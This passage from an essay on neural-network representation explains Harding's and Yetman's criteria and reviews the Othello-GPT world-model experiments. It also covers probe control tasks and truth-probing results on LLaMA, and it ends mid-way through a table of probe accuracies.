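Replacing the activation with random numbers might well satisfy this condition, but it would destroy a great deal else. So Harding adds a control condition, which requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions as before. She measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is

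$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{z} p(z) \log_2 \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to the labels that $p$ favours. The control condition for another property $Y$ is then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for all successful } g_Y \in \mathcal{G}_{Y,S_{\text{Dec}}}$$

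Suppose a probe for tense gives "present" a probability of 95% before the intervention. If it gives 94% afterwards, the divergence is about 0.001 bits, which is negligible. If it gives 5%, the divergence is 3.8 bits, and the intervention has changed tense as well as its intended target.

An ablate intervention for $Z$ satisfies the ablate condition for $Z$ and the control condition for every other property. Under Harding's test for Use, the system uses the information about $Z$ on an input $s$ if and only if an ablate intervention for $Z$ makes the output worse "in an expected way".

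An example from an anonymous referee shows why Harding needs the last phrase. After the text "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. An experimenter then ablates the information about the subject's number. Suppose the probes for number, which had given "singular" 99%, now give each label 50%, so their entropy has risen from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit. If the model was using this information to choose the verb, its probabilities for "is" and "are" should also move towards 50%. The experimenter uses the probes to check that the ablation removed the information, and the verb probabilities to test whether the model was relying on it.

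Now suppose that the output changes to 99% "was" and 1% "were". If the next word in the text is "is", log loss increases more than it did with the change to 50/50, because "is" now has almost no probability. Yet the model still distinguishes singular from plural as sharply as before, so the result is no evidence that it was using the information the experimenter meant to remove. The intervention seems to have disturbed tense instead. An experimenter who looked only at the drop in performance would wrongly take this result as stronger evidence than the 50/50 result.

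For some inputs, removing information about grammatical number shouldn't reduce the model's accuracy. After "The man with the children will", the right form is "wave" whether the subject is singular or plural. If the intervention makes the model choose the wrong form, Harding would conclude that it had failed the control condition. Such inputs can therefore reveal interference with properties that nobody has trained a probe for.

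The ablate condition is easier to meet than the example suggests, because it requires only that the probe's entropy rise. A drop in the probe's certainty from 99% to 95%, which raises its entropy to 0.29 bits, would be enough. Harding sees this as an advantage, because a small change is less likely to disturb other properties. Iterative null-space projection, a common method of removing information, makes a much larger change. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions in activation space that the probe relies on, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe can do better than chance. If a probe for another property relies on some of the same directions, the procedure damages that property too.

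### Misrepresentation: modifying and correcting an activation

If $h(D)$ carries no information about number, the model doesn't represent number at all. It misrepresents number only if its activations usually indicate the right label but a particular activation indicates the wrong one. This can happen because an earlier computation goes wrong or because the inputs have changed since training, although some philosophers would not count the second case as misrepresentation.

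"Indicates" has to mean something for the downstream system, which leads back to the missing decoder. Harding gives the same answer as before. The downstream system interprets an activation as having a certain label distribution just in case every successful proxy predicts that distribution from it. An intervention satisfies the modify condition for a chosen distribution $q_Z(s)$ if it moves all these predictions closer to it:

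$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

An intervention that also leaves other properties alone, as the control condition requires, is a modify intervention. It is a correct intervention if the chosen distribution is the true one, $p_Z(s)$. An activation misrepresents $Z$ if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

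One suggestion is that BERT rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it took "waltzes" for a verb. The true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1 and every other label 0, so the divergence is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". If an intervention raises that probability from 5% to 90%, the divergence falls from 4.3 bits to 0.15. The intervention is correct if the other plausible probes shift the same way and probes for other properties barely change. If the suggestion is right, BERT should then give "grammatical" a higher probability.

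This test involves correcting a failure, so it can't be run on a model that always gets the task right. But the criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible. An experimenter could instead take an activation that indicates the right label, use a modify intervention to push it towards a wrong label, and check whether the output becomes wrong in the way that label implies. If it does, there is good reason to think the activation could have misrepresented the property.

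Gradient-based methods come closest to this in practice. They calculate how a small change to each number in the activation would affect the probe's loss for the target label, move the activation a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. With $\alpha$ as the size of the step, each update is

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \nabla_{h} L_{\text{CE}}\big(p_Z(s),\, g_Z(h)\big)$$

Nothing in this rule protects other properties. Harding proposes building the control condition into the loss, by adding a penalty for every other property whose probe changes its prediction:

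$$L(h) = L_{\text{CE}}\big(p_Z(s),\, g_Z(h)\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(g_Y(h(s)),\, g_Y(h)\big)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the original activation, $h$ is the edited one, and $\lambda_Y$ sets the weight of each property. Replacing $p_Z(s)$ with equal probabilities for all the labels would turn the procedure into an ablation.

A simpler method is to swap in an activation from another sentence. To change number, an experimenter could run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and paste the resulting activation into its processing of "The keys to the cabinet". Because the two sentences differ only in number, the swap can serve as a modify intervention, but Harding points out that this assumes the model correctly represents the sentence that supplies the activation, here "The key to the cabinet". The swap shows what happens when the model uses the activation from another input,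 which may differ from what would happen if the activation correctly represented the new number. This matters most when explaining errors, since the model may misrepresent both sentences.

### Four idealisations

No experimenter can test all plausible probes. Leaving some out can make an ablation look ineffective if the model decodes the property in a way that none of the tested probes captures. It can also hide damage to another property. Harding advises training many probes and treating them as a sample from the full set. This takes little compute because each new probe can reuse the recorded activations. She also mentions a method by Tucker and colleagues that blanks out random parts of the activation while the probe trains, so a single probe has to learn several ways of extracting the same information.

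No intervention could literally satisfy the control condition for "all" other properties. For example, let $Y$ be the property of having a singular subject and a verb in the present tense. An intervention that makes number uncertain and leaves tense alone must also make $Y$ uncertain. The condition makes sense only for properties that aren't defined in terms of $Z$, and there are still too many of those to check. Harding recommends controlling for any property that appears in a plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, including properties that no linguist would have thought of but that researchers find by examining the activations. Keeping the intervention as small as possible helps avoid changing the rest.

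Correlated properties, such as being a plural noun and referring to several objects, are also hard to distinguish. An experimenter can look for inputs that have one property but not the other, such as sentences about a single pair of scissors. They can also compare the intervention with random changes of the same size, to see how much disturbance any such change would cause. If no intervention can separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents. Harding notes that philosophers know this problem from other representations, and she doesn't try to solve it.

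The last idealisation concerns the distance between $h$ and the output. If $h$ comes from an early layer, later components may compensate for the damage. The altered activation may also be so unlike anything the model normally produces that the output becomes strange for reasons unrelated to $Z$. As one remedy, researchers can convert the activation at each layer after the intervention into next-token probabilities, as though that layer were the final one, and see where the effect of the intervention appears or fades.

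Because an experiment can fall short in all these ways, Harding thinks the amount of evidence needed depends on what a researcher wants to explain. She presents the criteria as building blocks that different philosophical theories will combine differently, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions for representation. But she adds that engineers can treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

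### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman offers an account that overlaps heavily with Harding's. An internal state $R$ of a system represents a feature $z$ if it meets four conditions:

- Information: $R$ carries information about $z$.
- Exploitability: the system is able to exploit that information.
- Behavior: exploiting it enables the system's robust behaviour in relation to $z$.
- Role: $R$ plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

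Yetman illustrates the three criteria with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and its owner can exploit this information if they can navigate by it. Exploitability would fail if they could only use the map to soak up spilled milk. Behavior requires that the map enable them to find their way robustly, so that they would still succeed if circumstances changed slightly or had been slightly different. Role is needed because the map also carries information about many other things, such as the ink that was available at the printing works. The owner does nothing that relates to the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

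Yetman argues that his four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation. He takes no position on whether they are necessary, and he doubts that anyone can give a full conceptual analysis. His Information condition is nearly identical to Harding's, although any amount of information above zero satisfies it. His Behavior and Role conditions together serve much the same purpose as Harding's Use condition. The substantive disagreements between the two accounts are about tasks and misrepresentation.

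### Does a representation belong to a task?

On Harding's definitions, a model represents a property relative to a task. Yetman thinks this limits too much what a representation can explain. If someone has a map of Toronto, it should help explain how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. If the map were a representation only relative to the first trip, it could not help explain the others.

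Harding could reply that the experimenter chooses $D$, which can contain one route or every route in the city. She could add that Yetman's account needs a range of cases too. Mutual information depends on how often each case occurs, so his Information condition has no definite value until someone specifies the inputs. Robustness also depends on the cases, since a person whose map covers only Toronto doesn't navigate robustly in Montreal. Yetman accepts this in his discussion of heuristics, where he calls evaluations of robustness "task- and environment-specific".

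This reply solves only part of the problem. Suppose that one state makes a model choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and, later in the text, makes it choose "them" over "it". Yetman can say directly that the model represents grammatical number and that this explains both choices. Under Harding's definitions, we can say whether the model represents number for each task, or for the two combined, but we need a further argument to extend the result to a third task. Her caution seems right for experimental work, because a result about verbs is only weak evidence about pronouns. Researchers can strengthen that evidence by running the test on pronouns.

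### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman's objection to the third criterion goes back to Shea's link between representation and success. Someone who misaligns the compass rose on an accurate map of Toronto, and makes only half the right turns it calls for, will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the city accurately. If another map shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. A system can therefore fail with an accurate representation or succeed with a mostly inaccurate one, depending on how it uses the representation. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and that misrepresentation doesn't belong in a list of criteria.

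Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, so the person with the reversed map is not a counterexample. Their map happens to be accurate, but it could have been wrong. Harding says that misrepresentation "typically – though not always" makes performance worse, and she does not claim that every failure comes from a misrepresentation.

The example causes more trouble for Harding's test of Use. The test checks whether performance worsens after an ablation, but this person already gets lost every time. If someone smudged the map so that this person wandered at random, they might reach their destination more often. By Harding's definition they would not be using the map, although they plainly are. Harding recommends testing Use on inputs where the system succeeds, which avoids the case without explaining it. Shea's account gives a better reason to set it aside, because neither selection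 nor learning would stabilise a way of reading maps that always fails. Training a network adjusts the upstream and downstream parts together to lower the loss, so it tends to remove such mismatches, though one could remain on inputs unlike the training data.

Harding can ask which property and which task the highway map example concerns. A driver who keeps to the highways uses only the map's information about highways, which is correct. The errors about side streets don't affect this trip, but they would affect a trip to a house on a side street, and correcting them would then improve the result. Yetman anticipates this appeal to the task and replies that he has already given reasons against it. Those reasons are much weaker once he has granted that robustness depends on the task.

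Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be wrong, since nobody can know something false. This is true of knowledge as a state of a whole person, but Harding's criteria concern the states of a system's parts. The brain state that normally underlies a person's knowledge of where the feeder hangs could persist after someone else moves the feeder, and it would then be wrong.

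Harding and Yetman disagree less about representations than about how to identify them. Yetman accepts that representations can be wrong, since a person can navigate with an inaccurate map, but he denies that a researcher has to show that a state can be wrong to establish that it is a representation. However, his four conditions don't define what it would mean for BERT to represent "waltzes" as a verb. They could establish that a state carries information about parts of speech and contributes to the model's output, without establishing which part of speech it indicates in a particular sentence. Harding's modify intervention can show this, and it is a more demanding test than ablation because many kinds of damage make a model's output worse, but few change it to the particular output that a chosen label implies.

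## The Othello experiments

Harding's tests are easier to run on a board game than on English, because the experimenter knows the true state at every step and controls all the training data. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. The model's predictions suggested that it tracked the board, but the researchers didn't look for the board in its activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for the board in a model's activations in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the simpler game of Othello.

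### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs. The enclosed discs change colour. Black moves first and could play C5, which encloses the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

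A list of moves doesn't record which discs changed colour. When a move to C5 turns the disc on D5 black, the list shows only "C5", and a disc can change colour many times before the game ends.

Othello-GPT, the network Li and colleagues trained, has 8 layers, and each activation contains 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile that starts empty. The input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to C5, which player made which move, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 championship games between expert human players.

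In a synthetic game, every legal move is equally likely to come next. The predictor with the lowest possible log loss therefore assigns equal probability to each legal move and none to the others. The board and the player to move determine which moves are legal, so the board is the kind of hidden variable that training should favour if the compression argument is right.

On games that weren't in its training data, the synthetic model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one on 20 million games that never opened with C5. There are only four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The new model's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

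Yetman cites this result against the view that models work like look-up tables. But the measure is lenient, because most positions have several legal moves and the model has to produce only one. Some boards that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, as Li and colleagues point out, although the model is never given a board.

### Reading the board from activations

For each tile, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict "black", "white" or "empty" from the activation at the latest move. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes on the synthetic model had error rates of at least 20%, only slightly better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights.

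Li and colleagues then added a hidden layer to the probe:

$$p(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 h)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine parts of the activation in ways that a weighted sum cannot. The error rate fell to 1.7% at layer 7 of the synthetic model and was 9.4% at the best layer of the championship model.

A probe with a hidden layer might compute the board from an activation that contained only the list of moves. The random network helps to check this, since its activations also preserve some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe's error rate on that network was about 26%, hardly better than the linear probe's, so it can't have been computing the board from that information. The comparison isn't perfect, because training may also make the moves easier to extract.

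Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a stricter baseline that involves no network. A classifier receives a summary of the game that records whether each tile has been played, by which player and how long ago, but it never computes a change of colour. This is the board as it would look if discs kept their original colours, and it predicts the true state of about 80% of tiles. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the network computes changes of colour only if it exceeds this floor. Garg measures how much of the remaining gap it closes:

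$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

On the synthetic model, Garg's linear probes for black and white were 74% accurate, below the floor. The nonlinear probes reached 89%, closing 45% of the gap between the floor and 100%. Garg trained them on much less data than Li and colleagues used, so their accuracy understates what the activations contain. The 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would close about nine-tenths of the gap if the same floor applied to their games.

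### Changing one disc

To find out whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues edited activations so that the probe gave a different state for one tile. Suppose that the game so far is just "C5" and the experimenter wants to change D5 from black to white. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network up to a chosen layer and take the activation at the latest move.
2. Apply the gradient-based method that Harding discusses, moving the activation in small steps that lower the probe's loss for "white" on D5.
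3. Put the edited activation back and run the next layer.
4. Edit the result in the same way, and continue until the last layer.
5. Compare the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The repeated edits are necessary because the network can undo a single one. In longer games, attention heads keep collecting information from earlier positions, which still reflect the original board. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe at layer 6 gave its original colour again. The edit held after they repeated it at later layers.

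With D5 edited to white in the example, white's legal moves should be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. B5, D3 and F5 would be newly legal, and C6 would no longer be legal because it depended on enclosing a black disc on D5. No real game can reach this board, because playing C5 always turns D5 black, so the model can't have memorised what comes next.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on positions reachable through legal play and 1,000 on unreachable ones. If the edited board had five legal moves, for example, they took the model's five most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Measured against the edited board, the model's predictions without an edit averaged 2.68 errors for reachable positions and 2.59 for unreachable ones. Editing five layers, starting with layer 4, reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

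The two lists of moves in each test have the same length, so each illegal move in the model's list means that a legal one is missing. Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 errors per test means that the predictions matched the edited board exactly in at least 94% of the tests.

The results also depend on the layer where the edits begin. Edits to early layers change activations that don't yet represent the board reliably. If the edits begin only in the last few layers, the probe decodes the new board, but too few layers remain to turn that board into new predictions. The failure of these late edits is evidence that the edits don't simply write a list of moves into the output.

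Li and colleagues also used these edits to map which tiles a prediction depends on. They changed each tile in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the synthetic model, the tiles with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move enclosed discs along two lines, breaking one line didn't rule it out, which is correct because the other line still made it legal. The maps for the championship model also included many other tiles. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since an expert's choice depends on more than what is legal.

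### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe on the same synthetic model then reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 75.0% for linear probes and 98.7% for nonlinear probes using black and white labels.

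Relabelling doesn't alter the activations, so it may seem odd that it could turn a nonlinear code into a linear one. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours". Let $t$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then a product:

$$c = m \times t$$

Suppose that the activation stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes a score $am + bt + k$, which must be positive for black and negative for white. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$. The scores for these two cases add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. A disc is white when $m$ and $t$ differ, and those two scores also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative. No values of $a$, $b$ and $k$ can satisfy both requirements.

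A network with one hidden layer can compute a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is, because the sum $\text{ReLU}(m+t) + \text{ReLU}(-m-t)$ is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could therefore have recovered colour this way.

This also explains why linear probes for black and white didn't do worse. About 53% of tiles are empty, and linear probes can identify those. Guessing the colour of the other 47% at random would give an overall accuracy of about 76%, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

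The relative labels suit the game, because a move is legal if it encloses a line of "yours" between two of "mine", whichever colour the player has. With black and white labels, the network would need a separate version of the rule for each player. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same linear code, even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

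Linear directions also make the edits simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a constant multiple of the "mine" direction for that tile to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 from gradient-based edits. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

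These edits, too, had to cover several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that the network corrects for the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of a world model, argues that Othello-GPT builds its representation of the board gradually, and that many layers both add to it and use it. In Li and colleagues' results, editing one layer still has some effect, but fully controlling the represented board may require changing it wherever the network uses it.

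Nanda and colleagues also traced part of how the network constructs the board. Attention heads in the first layer give later positions in the sequence information about which tiles have been played. Before that layer's MLP runs, a linear probe can already distinguish empty tiles from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The network needs more layers to compute ownership, because it depends on which discs have changed colour. The activations also linearly encode which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board on which that disc hadn't changed.

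However, the model's internal board doesn't account for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model's own output step would sometimes have given the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first recovered the whole board correctly. This still happened when the probes had to recover only 90% of the board, or only the tiles needed to make each move legal. Late in the game, few tiles are empty and most of those are playable, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the internal board in the second half of the game changed the predictions as expected, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The board may be one of several ways the model finds legal moves. Claims that the model relies on many local rules, such as those in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), also raise this possibility.

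### Seven other models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. On the full synthetic data, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of the results were illegal. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse. For example, GPT-2's error rate on the full championship data was 5.6% without pretraining and 13.6% with it.

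Yuan and Søgaard claim "considerably stronger evidence" for world models than Li and colleagues or Nanda and colleagues had provided. They rely mainly on an accuracy of up to 99% in what they call unsupervised grounding. They take this result to mean that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board.

Their measurements compare models with one another. They gave two models the same games, recorded the activations from each model's final layer, and fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other. In the supervised version, they fitted the map using pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they fitted it without these pairs. They then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's, where 100% means that they point in the same direction. For the seven pairs of models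 tested, the unsupervised scores ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. The 99% figure doesn't appear among these results.

This comparison doesn't use the board state. Two models could have similar activations because both encode the board, but also because both encode the latest moves or assign similar probabilities to the next move. The last possibility is especially likely in the final layer, which feeds directly into the prediction. Landau and Keren's objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also applies here, since agreement between models doesn't establish what their activations are about.

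The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games each. When those games were synthetic, the models' top moves were illegal 27% to 38% of the time, so they can't have been good at tracking which moves were legal. High similarity between the models is therefore weak evidence that they share an accurate representation of the board.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked at which tiles had embeddings closest to that of the predicted move, and in their examples the closest tile was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learned something about the layout of the tiles, but not which discs were on them. The study shows that many kinds of language model can learn to make legal moves in Othello, but it included no interventions and adds little to the case that the models represent the board.

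### Information, Use and Misrepresentation in Othello-GPT

For Othello-GPT, the natural property to test is the state of one tile, and the natural task is predicting legal moves in synthetic games.

The evidence for Information is strong if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Harding defines a successful probe by its loss, but accuracy also sets a limit on how much information can be missing. For a probe that is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time on three labels, Fano's inequality gives

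$$H(Z \mid h) \leq -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e$$

A tile that is empty 53% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be "mine" or "yours" has an entropy of 1.47 bits. If a probe is wrong 0.4% of the time, at most 0.04 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 1.43 bits about the tile. Garg's comparison supports the same conclusion. Even with less training data, the linear probes for the relative labels closed 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. A summary that included rough guesses about which discs had flipped would raise the floor, but Garg didn't test one.

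The choice of labels also matters for Harding's linearity constraint. If only linear probes counted, the original experiment would not have shown that Othello-GPT carries information about the board in a form it could use. The model did carry this information, but Li and colleagues tested for the wrong property. A failed linear probe may therefore be a reason to reconsider the labels rather than the constraint.

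The Othello experiments test Use by replacing one tile's represented state with another, which is closer to Harding's modify interventions than to her ablations. The evidence for Use is strong because the edited board determines exactly which moves should become legal or illegal, and the model's output nearly always matches.

The experiments control less well for effects on other tiles, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an edit might change some of them unintentionally. They tried adding a penalty to the loss for changing the probe's predictions for other tiles, much as Harding recommends. With edits starting at layer 5, the average number of errors was 0.22 without the penalty. With the penalty, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 across nine strengths, and only one strength improved on 0.22. They concluded that the penalty doesn't clearly help.

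The list of predicted moves can reveal some unintended changes to the board. In the C5 example, an edit that also turned E4 black would make C4 and E6 illegal, so it would show up as errors in the list. But an unintended change to a disc that no current move depends on would go unnoticed.

These checks also can't easily rule out the influence of a correlated property, whether a disc has just been flipped. A disc that has just been flipped belongs to the player who flipped it, so at the next move it is always "yours". An edit that changes it to "mine" may also affect the model's representation of "flipped", which influences the predictions too. Editing discs that have not just been flipped would help to separate the two effects.

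The same edits provide indirect support for Misrepresentation. After D5 is edited to white, the activation indicates a disc that isn't there, and the model is expected to predict B5, which is illegal on the real board. Harding allows this test for systems that perform well, and it shows that an activation could represent the board incorrectly. It doesn't show that such errors cause the mistakes Othello-GPT makes without edits. To test that, an experimenter would have to find an illegal prediction, correct the tiles that the activation represents incorrectly, and check whether the prediction becomes legal.

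The synthetic model makes few mistakes, so the championship model is the natural choice for studying them. The championship model's top move is illegal about one time in nineteen, and the best nonlinear probes misclassify about six of the 64 tiles in an average position. The model might represent those tiles incorrectly, or the probe might be unable to read them. If correcting the tiles relevant to an illegal move lowered that move's probability, while equally large corrections elsewhere did not, the model would probably have represented the board incorrectly.

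The championship model might not represent a single board that could be corrected. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that the model can predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. Not every illegal move comes from a wrong board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sorts chess models' mistakes into seven types. Only two, moving a piece from an empty square and moving one of the opponent's pieces, are clear signs of a wrong board. The others could also result from not having learned the rules. In Othello, the clearest sign of a wrong board would be a move onto an occupied tile, while a move that encloses no discs could have either cause.

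Cao and colleagues come closest to the experiment that Misrepresentation calls for, although they studied the synthetic model. They generated 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, and 115 contained an illegal move. They also trained linear probes to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, with 89% accuracy, but for this test they had inserted the illegal moves themselves. They leave interventions to future work. The intervention they propose would push activations towards illegal moves, which would show again that the model can be made to fail but wouldn't correct failures that occurred without interference.

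Passes could provide cases for such a correction in the synthetic model. The move list doesn't mark them, so nothing in the input shows when the same colour moves twice in a row. Garg found that 98.67% of the model's top moves were legal after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. If the model sometimes keeps alternating between the players as though no pass had occurred, it would have "mine" and "yours" reversed on every disc, and its illegal moves would often be legal for the opponent. Swapping the two labels across the whole board should then make its predictions legal.

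## When probes and interventions mislead

In Othello, the rules determine exactly how the model's predictions should change when an experimenter edits a disc. Experiments on ordinary language rarely have such a check. Researchers typically show that a probe can extract a property from a model's activations and that changing those activations changes the output, and conclude that the model represents the property. Both results can hold even when the conclusion is false. The probe may be computing the property itself, or detecting something that accompanies it. The intervention may also change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

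### Probes that memorise

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The probes used each word's activation to choose among 45 parts of speech. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons both scored about 97%.

A probe could get most of the way to this score by recognising the word. "Cabinet" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can tell which word produced the activation could store the answer in its own weights. To measure this capacity, Hewitt and Liang designed a control task. They drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and used it as the label wherever that word occurred, so "cabinet" might count as an adverb throughout. Since nothing about English connects the words to these labels, a probe can do well only by identifying each word and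 memorising its label. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. The probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

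A probe with low selectivity may have reached a high score by memorising its answers. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

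Control tasks can also reveal differences between trained and random networks that probe accuracy misses. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version whose recurrent layers had random weights, so accuracy alone suggests that training taught that layer almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, where individual words were easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the trained layer rely less on recognising words and more on something ELMo learned.

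A flexible probe can also introduce errors. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct label is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. An experimenter looking for flaws in ELMo's representations might wrongly attribute this error to them.

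*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its method, which extracts a property by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection. The same kind of linear probe scored about 76% on the control task with the untrained network, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily each word can be identified from the activations, not only on the probe.

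The original control task excludes only one shortcut, memorising a label for each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. Other shortcuts need separate controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning succeed when pasted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores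 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Probes that find a correlate

A probe can track the wrong property even if it has memorised nothing. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reconstructed an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, training probes to separate true statements from false ones using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B. The statements were simple, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on some topics and tested them on another, to check that they hadn't just learned about one subject. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

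Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The first probes had been trained without any negated statements. In a second round, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements, including those whose negations appeared in the test, and on negated statements from the other topic.

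| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second round | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

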